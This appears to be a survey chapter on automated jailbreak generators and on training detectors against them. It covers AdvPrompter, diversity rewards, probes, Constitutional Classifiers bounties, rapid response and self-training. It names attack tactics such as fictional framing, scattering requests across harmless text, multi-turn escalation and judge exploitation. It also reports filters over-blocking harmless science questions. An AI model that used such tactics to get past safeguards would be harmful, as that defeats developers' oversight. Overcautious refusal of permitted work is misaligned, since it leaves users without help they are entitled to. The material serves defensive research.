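*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator against one particular target, whereas Zeng and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned one on a partly hand-made corpus without reference to any target. AdvPrompter makes its own collection as it trains. For each harmful request, a search procedure looks for a phrase that reads like ordinary text and, when added to the request, makes the target more likely to agree. The generator is trained to assign higher likelihood to those phrases, then supplies better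 candidates for the next search.

For defence, Paulus and colleagues had AdvPrompter write 2,000 attacks on each of two targets, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each target to refuse them. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. On requests outside the training set, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 43.3% to 0.9% for Vicuna and from 58.7% to zero for Mistral. Both targets' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.3 points or less.

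Paulus and colleagues then trained AdvPrompter further against the hardened targets. Its success rate was then about a third of what it had been against the original targets. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the first test suggested, because the generator in that test had not been trained against the hardened targets. They left further rounds of alternately training the generator and the targets to later research.

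Tava's follow-up experiment shows a similar gap between refusing known attacks and stopping new ones. Late in training, the target had moved towards the preferred reply on every pair sampled from its latest training examples, but between 57% and 65% of the attacker's new prompts still worked. Each update to the target used at most 96 pairs, so more thorough training might have done better.

### Three ways to keep attacks varied

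A defence that covers only the generator's favourite attacks leaves the others open, so researchers have tried to make generators write more varied ones. One remedy adds a reward for novelty:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x) + \lambda\,n(x)],$$

where $n(x)$ is higher for attacks that are less like earlier ones and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adapted this idea from other uses of reinforcement learning to the set-up of Perez and colleagues.

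In the X/Y example, suppose an attack's score is its family's success rate plus half the share of current attacks that come from the other family. X and Y then score equally when X makes up 12% of attacks, so the mix settles there, with an overall success rate of 35%. If the weight were below 0.38 instead of one half, Y would always score higher and X would disappear. A novelty bonus therefore has to be large relative to the difference in success rates to keep both families in the mix.

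*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests a bonus of this kind, which rewards attacks for differing from a reference set. The bonus slightly lowered the success rate in tests that resembled the generator's training, but raised it in tests that didn't. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model. But in some configurations the bonus made training fail completely. These included the configuration that had worked best without it, and the researchers could not explain why.

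Another remedy is to stop maximising the average reward. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the generator to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}.$$

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to sample this way. An attack with half the reward of the best one should appear half as often, so the model shouldn't produce only the best attack. If there are nine possible X prompts for every Y prompt, the target mix is 31% X and 69% Y. One round of retraining on successes gives the same mix, but further GFlowNet training doesn't change the target.

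The result still depends on the shape of the reward. If the trainer uses the square of each family's success rate as the reward, the target mix becomes 2% X and 98% Y, the same as after two rounds of retraining. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that training could be too sensitive to how sharply the reward was peaked. The researchers therefore used the GFlowNet only to collect successful prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to maximize the likelihood of those prompts.

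*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) compares these methods using GPT-2, a small model, as the attacker. Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed, and neither prompting with examples nor likelihood training produced meaningful attacks. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) extends the approach to Turkish.

*Active Attacks* (2025) found that generators using either remedy, a novelty reward or GFlowNets, wrote varied prompts, but each ended up writing attacks in a single category of harm. The paper's own method adapts the environment during training so that the generator moves from easy attacks to harder ones. Combined with a GFlowNet, this method found attacks in 6 of 11 categories.

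These categories describe only the topic of an attack, though. A generator could cover six topics with one tactic, or use many tactics on one topic. Tava's measure compares only attacks on the same request, so it doesn't measure variety in topic. A developer who wants to train a detector probably needs variety in both topic and tactic, and a single diversity score doesn't show which kind a generator has.

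The third remedy is to choose the tactic in advance. The generator learns $p_\theta(x \mid g, t)$, the probability of an attack given a goal $g$ and a tactic $t$, and the trainer decides how often to request each tactic. If the trainer requests X and Y equally often, half the attacks belong to X and the success rate is 21%. WildTeaming similarly uses random combinations of tactics, but without training a generator.

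Rainbow Teaming, another 2024 method, fills a grid of attack styles and types of harm with prompts and repeatedly rewrites them. As Paulus and colleagues point out, it can only produce prompts for the styles and harms in the grid. Choosing a list of tactics in advance keeps attacks varied within that list but does little to find tactics outside it.

### New kinds of attack or new combinations?

The training objectives mostly change how often a generator writes what it could already write. In the X/Y example, a family Z that the starting model never writes has a share of zero, and multiplying that by a success rate still gives zero. The formula for penalised reinforcement learning also leaves it at zero. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so new kinds of attack are possible in principle. But an attack that never comes up in training can't earn a reward, so it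 can become more likely only if what the generator learns from other attacks carries over to it.

Tava's results suggest that training made existing kinds of attack more common rather than producing new ones. Fictional and hypothetical framing came to dominate the successful attacks in the first experiment, and about 5% of the untrained attacker's prompts in the follow-up already used it. All the successful attacks in the first experiment also fit one of seven familiar families. This is weak evidence that nothing new appeared, because a program assigned each prompt to the nearest family and would have labelled a prompt "other" only if it resembled none of them.

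Paulus and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 2 model also beat Vicuna on more requests as they allowed it more attempts. Some of the benefit of training may therefore be that the model needs fewer attempts to find attacks it would eventually have written anyway.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) claims that trained attackers learned novel strategies. As evidence, it reports that their attacks had a diversity score 4.1% higher than the untrained model's. It also reports the untrained model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, which was 8.6 on its own attacks and 20.0 on the trained attacker's.

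Neither number shows that the strategies were new. Higher perplexity means that the untrained model would have been less likely to write the text, which could be due to unusual wording or poor writing. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, the unreadable strings from an older search method had a perplexity of around 100,000. An attack can also have high perplexity even if people have been sharing it on forums for years.

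A more direct test is to compare the attack with a list of known tactics. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) has a language model extract the manipulation from a jailbreak and label it novel only if it doesn't reasonably fit any known type. The result depends on how broadly the list defines tactics. Very little will count as novel if the list includes "put the request in a misleading context", and almost everything will if it lists individual cover stories.

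*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) looks at jailbreaks in general and reports that most of them recombine skills from a common set. A compact dictionary of these skills is enough to reconstruct attacks that it was not built from. The dictionary's small size makes this more convincing, since a large enough one could reconstruct anything. But the result concerns most jailbreaks, not all, and a rare exception could matter more to a defender than many familiar combinations.

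A stronger experiment would be to leave one family of attacks out of the corpus and see whether the generator writes it anyway. The starting model was probably trained on jailbreaks from the internet, so the researchers would first need to sample from it a very large number of times to check that it doesn't already produce that family. Experts could then sort a mix of the generator's successful attacks and human-written ones without knowing which were which. This would also show how often people invent something new, a comparison needed to interpret the generator's score.

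Researchers could also look for new tactics by training a target against every tactic on a fixed list, including reworded versions and combinations, and then checking which generated attacks still work. If a generated attack succeeds but reworded versions of known attacks fail, it may use something not on the list. If the reworded versions also succeed, the target's training was probably incomplete.

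*GPT-Red* (2026) describes the model's attacks as novel and strongly diverse. OpenAI's researchers judged diversity partly by reading the attacks. They also acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

Recombined attacks can still be useful for defence. Dabas and colleagues trained models on varied combinations of known skills and report strong resistance to jailbreaks that were not in the training data. If that result holds widely, a developer can prepare for many future attacks with a generator that only recombines old ones, but will still need people to look for tactics that the old attacks don't use.

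## How does a collection become a detector?

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score is high enough. In symbols, a trained function $s_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector flags $x$ when

$$s_\theta(x)\ge\tau.$$

Training on the corpus sets the model's parameters, $\theta$. The operator then chooses the threshold, $\tau$, and can change it later without retraining the detector.

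### From labels to scores

Each prompt $x_i$ in the corpus has a label $y_i$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. Training usually adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log s_\theta(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-s_\theta(x_i))\big].$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each prompt. An attack adds 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, 0.69 if its score is 0.5, and 4.6 if its score is 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most.

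Suppose the detector can't tell apart 100 prompts in the corpus, and 80 of them are attacks. The loss is lowest when all 100 get a score of 0.8. The score therefore estimates how common attacks are among similar prompts in the corpus. Attacks are much rarer among real users' prompts than in most corpora, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a user's prompt has an 80% chance of being an attack.

### Moving the threshold

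The example detector in the first section flagged 36 of 40 attacks and 4 of 200 harmless prompts. Suppose its threshold was 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 of 40 | 20 of 200 | 97.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 36 of 40 | 4 of 200 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 28 of 40 | 1 of 200 | 70% | 0.5% |

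Raising the threshold can only lower the detection rate and the false-alarm rate or leave them unchanged, so fewer false alarms may mean more missed attacks. Only a better score can raise the detection rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time.

If the scores were accurate probabilities for real traffic, the best threshold would depend only on the costs of the two mistakes. Flagging a prompt is worthwhile when

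$$s > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01.

The harm from missed jailbreaks and false alarms is hard to estimate, so developers often set a limit on false alarms instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat.

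### Four designs

Detectors differ mainly in the information they use to calculate the score. The simplest design is a small language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of words, and the whole model is trained on the corpus. This classifier reads only the prompt, so it works with any target model, including one that the operator can reach only through another company's service. But if it can't decode an encoded request or read an unusual language, it has to rely on the prompt's appearance.

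Another design starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on the lists, so retraining takes little compute when new attacks appear. But an attack and a harmless prompt can be very similar in meaning, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the PIN example, a story in which a character reads out the assistant's number may get a list similar to that of a harmless story about a safe-cracker.

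A larger language model can also learn to answer "attack" or "harmless", with the probability of "attack" as the score. Sharma and colleagues built their prompt classifier this way. This approach benefits from what the model has already learned about languages, encodings and chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. But a separate model has to process every prompt, and their two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

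The target model can itself be trained to act as the detector. *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned target models to add one word, "safe" or "harm", after each reply. Such a detector also reads the reply, so it can catch an attack whose prompt looked harmless. But during training, Wang and colleagues decided which replies were harmful by searching for refusal phrases, so the detector can learn the mistakes of that method.

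*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system uses a short instruction to prompt Claude to assess whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

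Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes errors. An attack that gets a model to comply may also cause it to classify the request as acceptable. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic acknowledges that its system can miss harm, especially when users deliberately try to evade it. The system flags conversations for review but doesn't block them.

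The remaining design, a probe, uses the target model's internal activations, which are the numbers that the model calculates as it reads and writes. A linear probe computes

$$s=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that training sets, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target computes $h$ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 operations per word or piece of a word for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, and 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe is about 21,000 times cheaper. But it requires access to the target's internals, and a new target needs a new probe.

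A probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it has to produce a score at every step, but the training label applies to the whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin identically, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the steps with the highest scores. This trains the probe to give a high score somewhere in a harmful exchange and low scores throughout a harmless one.

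They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the reply harmful and the detector never flagged it. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned language models and almost as well as the larger, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger model worked better than using either alone. They chose the combination's weights on the test data, which makes its result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

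In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use the target's probabilities for the first few words of its reply. They noticed that after a harmless prompt, one or two first words usually have a much higher probability than the rest, while after an attack the probabilities are more evenly spread. Their detector takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions and trains a simple classifier on these 250 numbers. These probabilities may be available even when the activations are not. They also tried the method on GPT-4 with only some of the probabilities.

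| Design | Information used | Added cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | The prompt's text | Low | Encodings and languages it hasn't learnt |
| Classifier on embeddings | A summary of the prompt's meaning | Low, and cheap to retrain | Attacks close in meaning to harmless prompts |
| Language model with a verdict | The prompt, and sometimes the reply | High for a separate model | Attacks that also mislead the model giving the verdict |
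| Probe | The target's activations | Almost none | Attacks that produce unfamiliar activations |

### Can a probe predict which attacks will work?

A probe could also predict which attacks will succeed, so that an operator could focus on those. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (The product is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 requests in plain wording.) They sent the attempts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

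The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt, before the target model had written anything. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the same jailbreak methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma and Qwen.

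Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which had no specific safety training, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different methods succeed through different features of the prompt, though they note that a common feature could exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

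The probes may also have learnt to recognise the methods. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, and the data contains equal numbers of both. A probe that only identifies the method can predict success with 90% accuracy, but that doesn't help it with a new method. Success rates in the study did differ a lot between methods. Against the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%.

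This is not the same task as distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts, because every prompt in the study was an attack. A detector can block an attack without predicting whether it will work. Fomin's classifiers, which also used internal activations, usually scored attacks higher than harmless prompts, even on datasets left out of training. Recognising an unfamiliar attack may be easier than predicting its success, although his measure isn't directly comparable with accuracy.

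### What harmless prompts teach a detector

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and that 600 of the attacks but only 10 of the harmless prompts use role-play. Then 98% of the role-play prompts (600 of 610) are attacks. A detector trained on this corpus can achieve a low loss on these prompts without learning anything about forbidden requests, and it will flag a novelist's harmless role-play prompts.

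If the developer replaces 590 of the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless role-play, each half contains 600 role-play prompts. Half of the role-play prompts are then attacks, the same share as in the whole corpus, so the detector has to use other features. Length needs balancing too, because if the attacks are long templates from forums and the harmless prompts are one-line questions, the detector can do well by measuring length.

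Harmless look-alikes remove these shortcuts, much as they reduced needless refusals when Jiang and colleagues trained a target model on WildJailbreak. Detectors also benefit from harmless prompts on the same topic as the attacks, because a detector trained on chemical weapons requests and film reviews could learn to flag all chemistry.

The test data also needs harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, since a detector that relies on a shortcut will pass any test that contains the same shortcut. Candogan and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a set of ordinary instructions and a set of questions paired with sentences. Wang and colleagues also tested on ordinary instructions. False positive rates on such prompts are weak evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag users who write fiction, test security or ask about poisons.

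### Training data from written rules

A collection contains only attacks that people have already tried, and it has many examples only for topics that interested them. Sharma and colleagues instead started with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. In their chemistry example, the rules forbid buying and purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining school chemistry and household chemicals.

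A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues then varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and added ordinary harmless prompts from contractors. Because the rules define the labels, a developer can cover a new danger by adding a category and generating more data. They found that the permitted categories were essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

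This method still depends on collected attacks for its list of techniques. It also covers only the topics in its rules. A classifier for weapons would not flag an attempt to extract a PIN, even if the prompt was obviously a jailbreak.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Many of the most successful attempts exploited the judge, for instance with long replies that earned points for general technical content.

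The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so this test doesn't show that it was usable. The researchers then expanded the permitted categories, changed the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons. In automated tests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to less than 5% with them. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which VentureBeat reported was not statistically significant. In the 3,000 hours of testing, the participants attacked only the prototype, not the later system with the low refusal rate.

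Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers but does not include it in the results. Further testing found two weaknesses. Some attacks scattered a request across harmless-looking text, and others got the model to disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. To save compute, they then added a less expensive first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, and the verdict combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned language model.

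The table gives their results for each version. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
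| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries. Assuming that discoveries are independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between tests.

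In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do within its rules, and a better-equipped attacker may do more.

### How much harmless traffic gets blocked?

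The 0.05% in the table is the share of all production queries that the system would have refused during a one-month trial. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, although some of the queries counted may have been real attacks. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the true false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but it could be lower.

The company also describes the figure as an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares it with the earlier 0.38%, which came from a different sample and was an increase in refusals. The later paper's own comparison shows a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The two versions in between refused slightly less than the final one.

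The false-alarm rate can also be low overall but high for one group of users. If 1% of queries come from biologists and all the false alarms are on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% means 5% of the biologists' queries are blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused more false alarms on chemistry-related questions.

Newer systems have had the same problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that switched flagged users to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, though not when the writer asked it again. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected the filters to affect less than 5% of sessions, and an immunologist complained that standard cancer terminology set them off. These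 reports show that over-blocking happened, but not how often. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the Fable filters also covered other subjects, including cybersecurity.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 99.7% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. If it processes a million prompts and one in every 1,000 is an attack, it flags 997 of the 1,000 attacks and 999 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so about half of its alarms are false.

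In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks among all prompts, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The same detector gives very different results as attacks become rarer:

| Attacks per million prompts | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 498,500 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,970 | 990 | 91% |
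| 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The first row resembles a typical test set, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. The scores need the same correction. If a detector learns accurate probabilities from a balanced corpus, a score of 0.9 means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. When only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A prompt would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being an attack.

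In the one-in-1,000 case, catching every attack would add only three true alarms. Halving the false positive rate would remove about 500 false alarms and make 67% of the remaining alarms correct. For a detector that blocks users automatically, small changes in the false positive rate therefore affect the share of correct alarms more than catching the last few attacks would, though one missed attack could do more damage than many false alarms.

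Two-stage systems are one way to reduce false alarms. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

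More false alarms are acceptable when a system only selects conversations for review than when it blocks them automatically. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, Zhang and colleagues' detection rate of 78% and false-alarm rate of 1% would give 780 true alarms and 9,990 false ones per million conversations. Only 7% of the alarms would be correct, which would be unacceptable for automatic blocking. In a review system, reviewers can start with the conversations that have the highest priority scores, and a false alarm takes reviewers' time without interrupting the user.

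## Does a detector keep up when attacks change?

A detector trained on old jailbreaks has to recognise later attacks. Some of these are much like the training data and others are very different from it, so researchers who say a detector generalises may have run any of three tests.

Suppose the training data for the PIN assistant's detector includes many users who claim to be administrators. The easiest test uses messages from new supposed administrators with different names and excuses. A harder test changes the form of the attack. The change may be small, such as telling the administrator's story in another language. Or the attack may come from a family missing from the training data, such as a request for a short story in which a character reads the PIN aloud. In the hardest test, an attacker adapts to this particular detector to get past it.

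Researchers can collect the prompts for a known-family or new-family test once and run them on every detector. An adaptive test needs new attacks for each detector, because an adaptive attack exploits the weaknesses of one detector.

### One observed attack and a thousand variants

No defence had yet stopped every jailbreak, so in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how well a developer could block a new one after seeing it only once or a few times. They tested known attacks and small variations on them.

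The researchers used six attack strategies. In one, a language model refines a prompt until the target complies. Another hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, and a third asks the target to add a warning instead of refusing. A fourth fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, a fifth approaches the forbidden subject over several turns, and the last writes the request in code. The researchers also prepared an altered form of each strategy that the defences were never trained on. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a detector from Meta.

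A single example is too little to train on, so the researchers had another language model write 1,000 variants for each strategy that kept the style of the observed attack but made different harmful requests. They call this jailbreak proliferation. Unlike an attack generator for red teaming, which should find new attacks, a proliferation generator should stay close to its example.

They compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

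| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Result on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Continues the training of Llama Guard 2 | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Clearly worse than on known forms |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on summaries of meaning | Clearly worse than on known forms |
| Guard with examples | Llama Guard 2 reads the five most similar attacks before its verdict | Smaller decline than for patterns or embeddings |
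| Protective text | Adds words to each user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Sometimes better than on known forms |

With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, not detection rates, so an attack that had worked half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its known form and 3.2% in its altered form.

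Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep refusals near their original level, so the guard's result didn't come from flagging more of everything. However, they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, which they acknowledge probably helped the guard.

### Why the number of variants mattered most

In a further experiment, the researchers combined known and altered attacks and varied how they produced the training data. Of the new attacks, 12% succeeded against a guard fine-tuned only on copies of the observed attacks. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did, roughly a ninefold reduction. Using the strongest model (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) to write the training data cut the success rate by only about 40%, and results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

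The training set was the same size whether it held copies or variants, so the ninefold reduction came from the different text, not longer training. A guard trained on copies of one attack can probably learn to recognise it by its topic, its length or a single phrase. The variants keep the strategy but change the request, so the topic no longer predicts the label. Writing a variant only requires applying a known trick to a new request. An 8-billion-parameter model can probably do that already, which would leave little for a stronger model to add.

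Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the writing models may also have differed in how varied their variants were and how often they refused to write them, which general ability scores don't measure. The comparison is also uneven, because the range for the number of variants starts at zero, while the range of writing models starts with a competent one. Only the fine-tuned guard gained this much from more variants. Attack success rates roughly halved against text patterns and embeddings, and the protective text barely improved.

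All of these results apply after someone has noticed the attack. The researchers assume that a developer can find harmful replies by reviewing them after users receive them, and their experiments supply at least one successful example of every strategy. The altered attacks also belong to strategies the developer has already seen, so the 93.6% doesn't apply to new families of attacks.

The delay in noticing a new jailbreak can matter more than the delay in retraining the detector. If people use a jailbreak 100 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and one day to retrain, people will use it 1,100 times before the detector blocks it. Halving the time to notice would prevent 500 of those uses, compared with 50 for halving the retraining time. Peng and colleagues therefore think that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than cases in which a single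 reply could do serious damage.

### Ten months without new labels

Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on the first month of their 2023 corpus missed more and more jailbreaks as attacks gradually changed. They tried self-training as a way to keep a detector up to date without people labeling each new attack. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of prompts, which people had labeled. Each week, the detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct.

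With thresholds that allowed 0.1% false positives, the results over the whole period were:

| Training | Jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.7% |

Self-training reduced misses from 42 per 1,000 jailbreaks to 3, the same number as with human labels. However, the corpus suits this method because about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from only 76 templates, paired with different harmful requests. Each template appears about 39 times on average, which gives the detector many chances to learn it. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

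A detector can improve by training on its own predictions. Suppose that 100 prompts of a new kind arrive in one week and the detector flags 70. Those 70 enter the training data as jailbreaks and the other 30 as harmless. If the retrained detector can't tell the 100 prompts apart, its loss is lowest when they all score 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag every similar prompt the next week.

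But if the detector flags only 30 in the first week, the best score for all of them is 0.3, so the next week it flags none. Another 100 attacks then enter the data labeled "harmless", and the score falls to 0.15. Correct labels would have pushed the score towards 1 from the start. Self-training thus extends the detector's majority label to the whole group, even when that label is wrong. Self-training works while each new kind of attack is similar enough to older ones for the detector to catch most of the new attacks.

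The experiments show some signs of this failure. When people labelled only the first week, a detector that never retrained caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Self-training lowered this to 97.5% with weekly updates, 96.7% with monthly ones and 96.3% with updates every two months. With human labels, the detector caught at least 99.7% on all three schedules.

Self-training also did slightly worse than no retraining when the researchers trained only the language model's last layer, catching 95.6% instead of 96.4%. The same happened when they saved computation by retraining the full model on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, and was therefore most likely to label wrongly.

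These differences are small, and the researchers ran each variation only once. In ten repeats of their main experiment, the result without retraining had an error margin of two percentage points, so a drop from 98.0% to 97.5% could be chance. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training from one week of labels still raised detection from 95.5% to 97.3%. The gap between self-training and human labels is better evidence that the detector was learning from its own mistakes.

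### Attacks from a missing family

A wholly new family leaves the detector with no earlier version to build on. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* describes a test of this. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on all but one type of jailbreak and then tested it on the type they had left out. They repeated this for five types:

| Type left out of training | Share detected |
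|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Posing as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming a special access mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

When all types could appear in training, the same kind of detector caught an average of 98.3% of attacks, so leaving one type out made little difference. But three of the five types are similar, because posing as a superior model, claiming special access and simulating a jailbroken model all pretend to give the target extra privileges. When one of these is left out, the training data still includes the other two. Ethical appeals are the most distinct type, and the detector missed them most often.

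The researchers trained classifiers to sort the unlabelled jailbreaks by type, but their accuracy was just over 80%, so some prompts of the omitted type probably stayed in the training data. Only ten of the labelled examples were ethical appeals. The paper gives no false positive rate for these tests, which makes the detection rates hard to judge.

Similar vocabulary may explain part of the result. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "ethical" and "guidelines", and the researchers suggest that jailbreaks tend to refer openly to the developer's rules. A detector that learns this pattern can recognise an unfamiliar type of forum jailbreak, but it will miss an attack that never mentions rules.

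Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on two families of computer-generated attacks that were much further from the training data. It caught 9% of one family and 12% of the other. The same approach had caught 99.7% of the human-written jailbreaks, though at a different false positive rate.

A second system, Active Monitoring, is meant for such cases. It looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful reply. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests, and flags it if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 40% of all prompts in one unseen family and 59% in the other. Among prompts that had drawn a harmful reply, it caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

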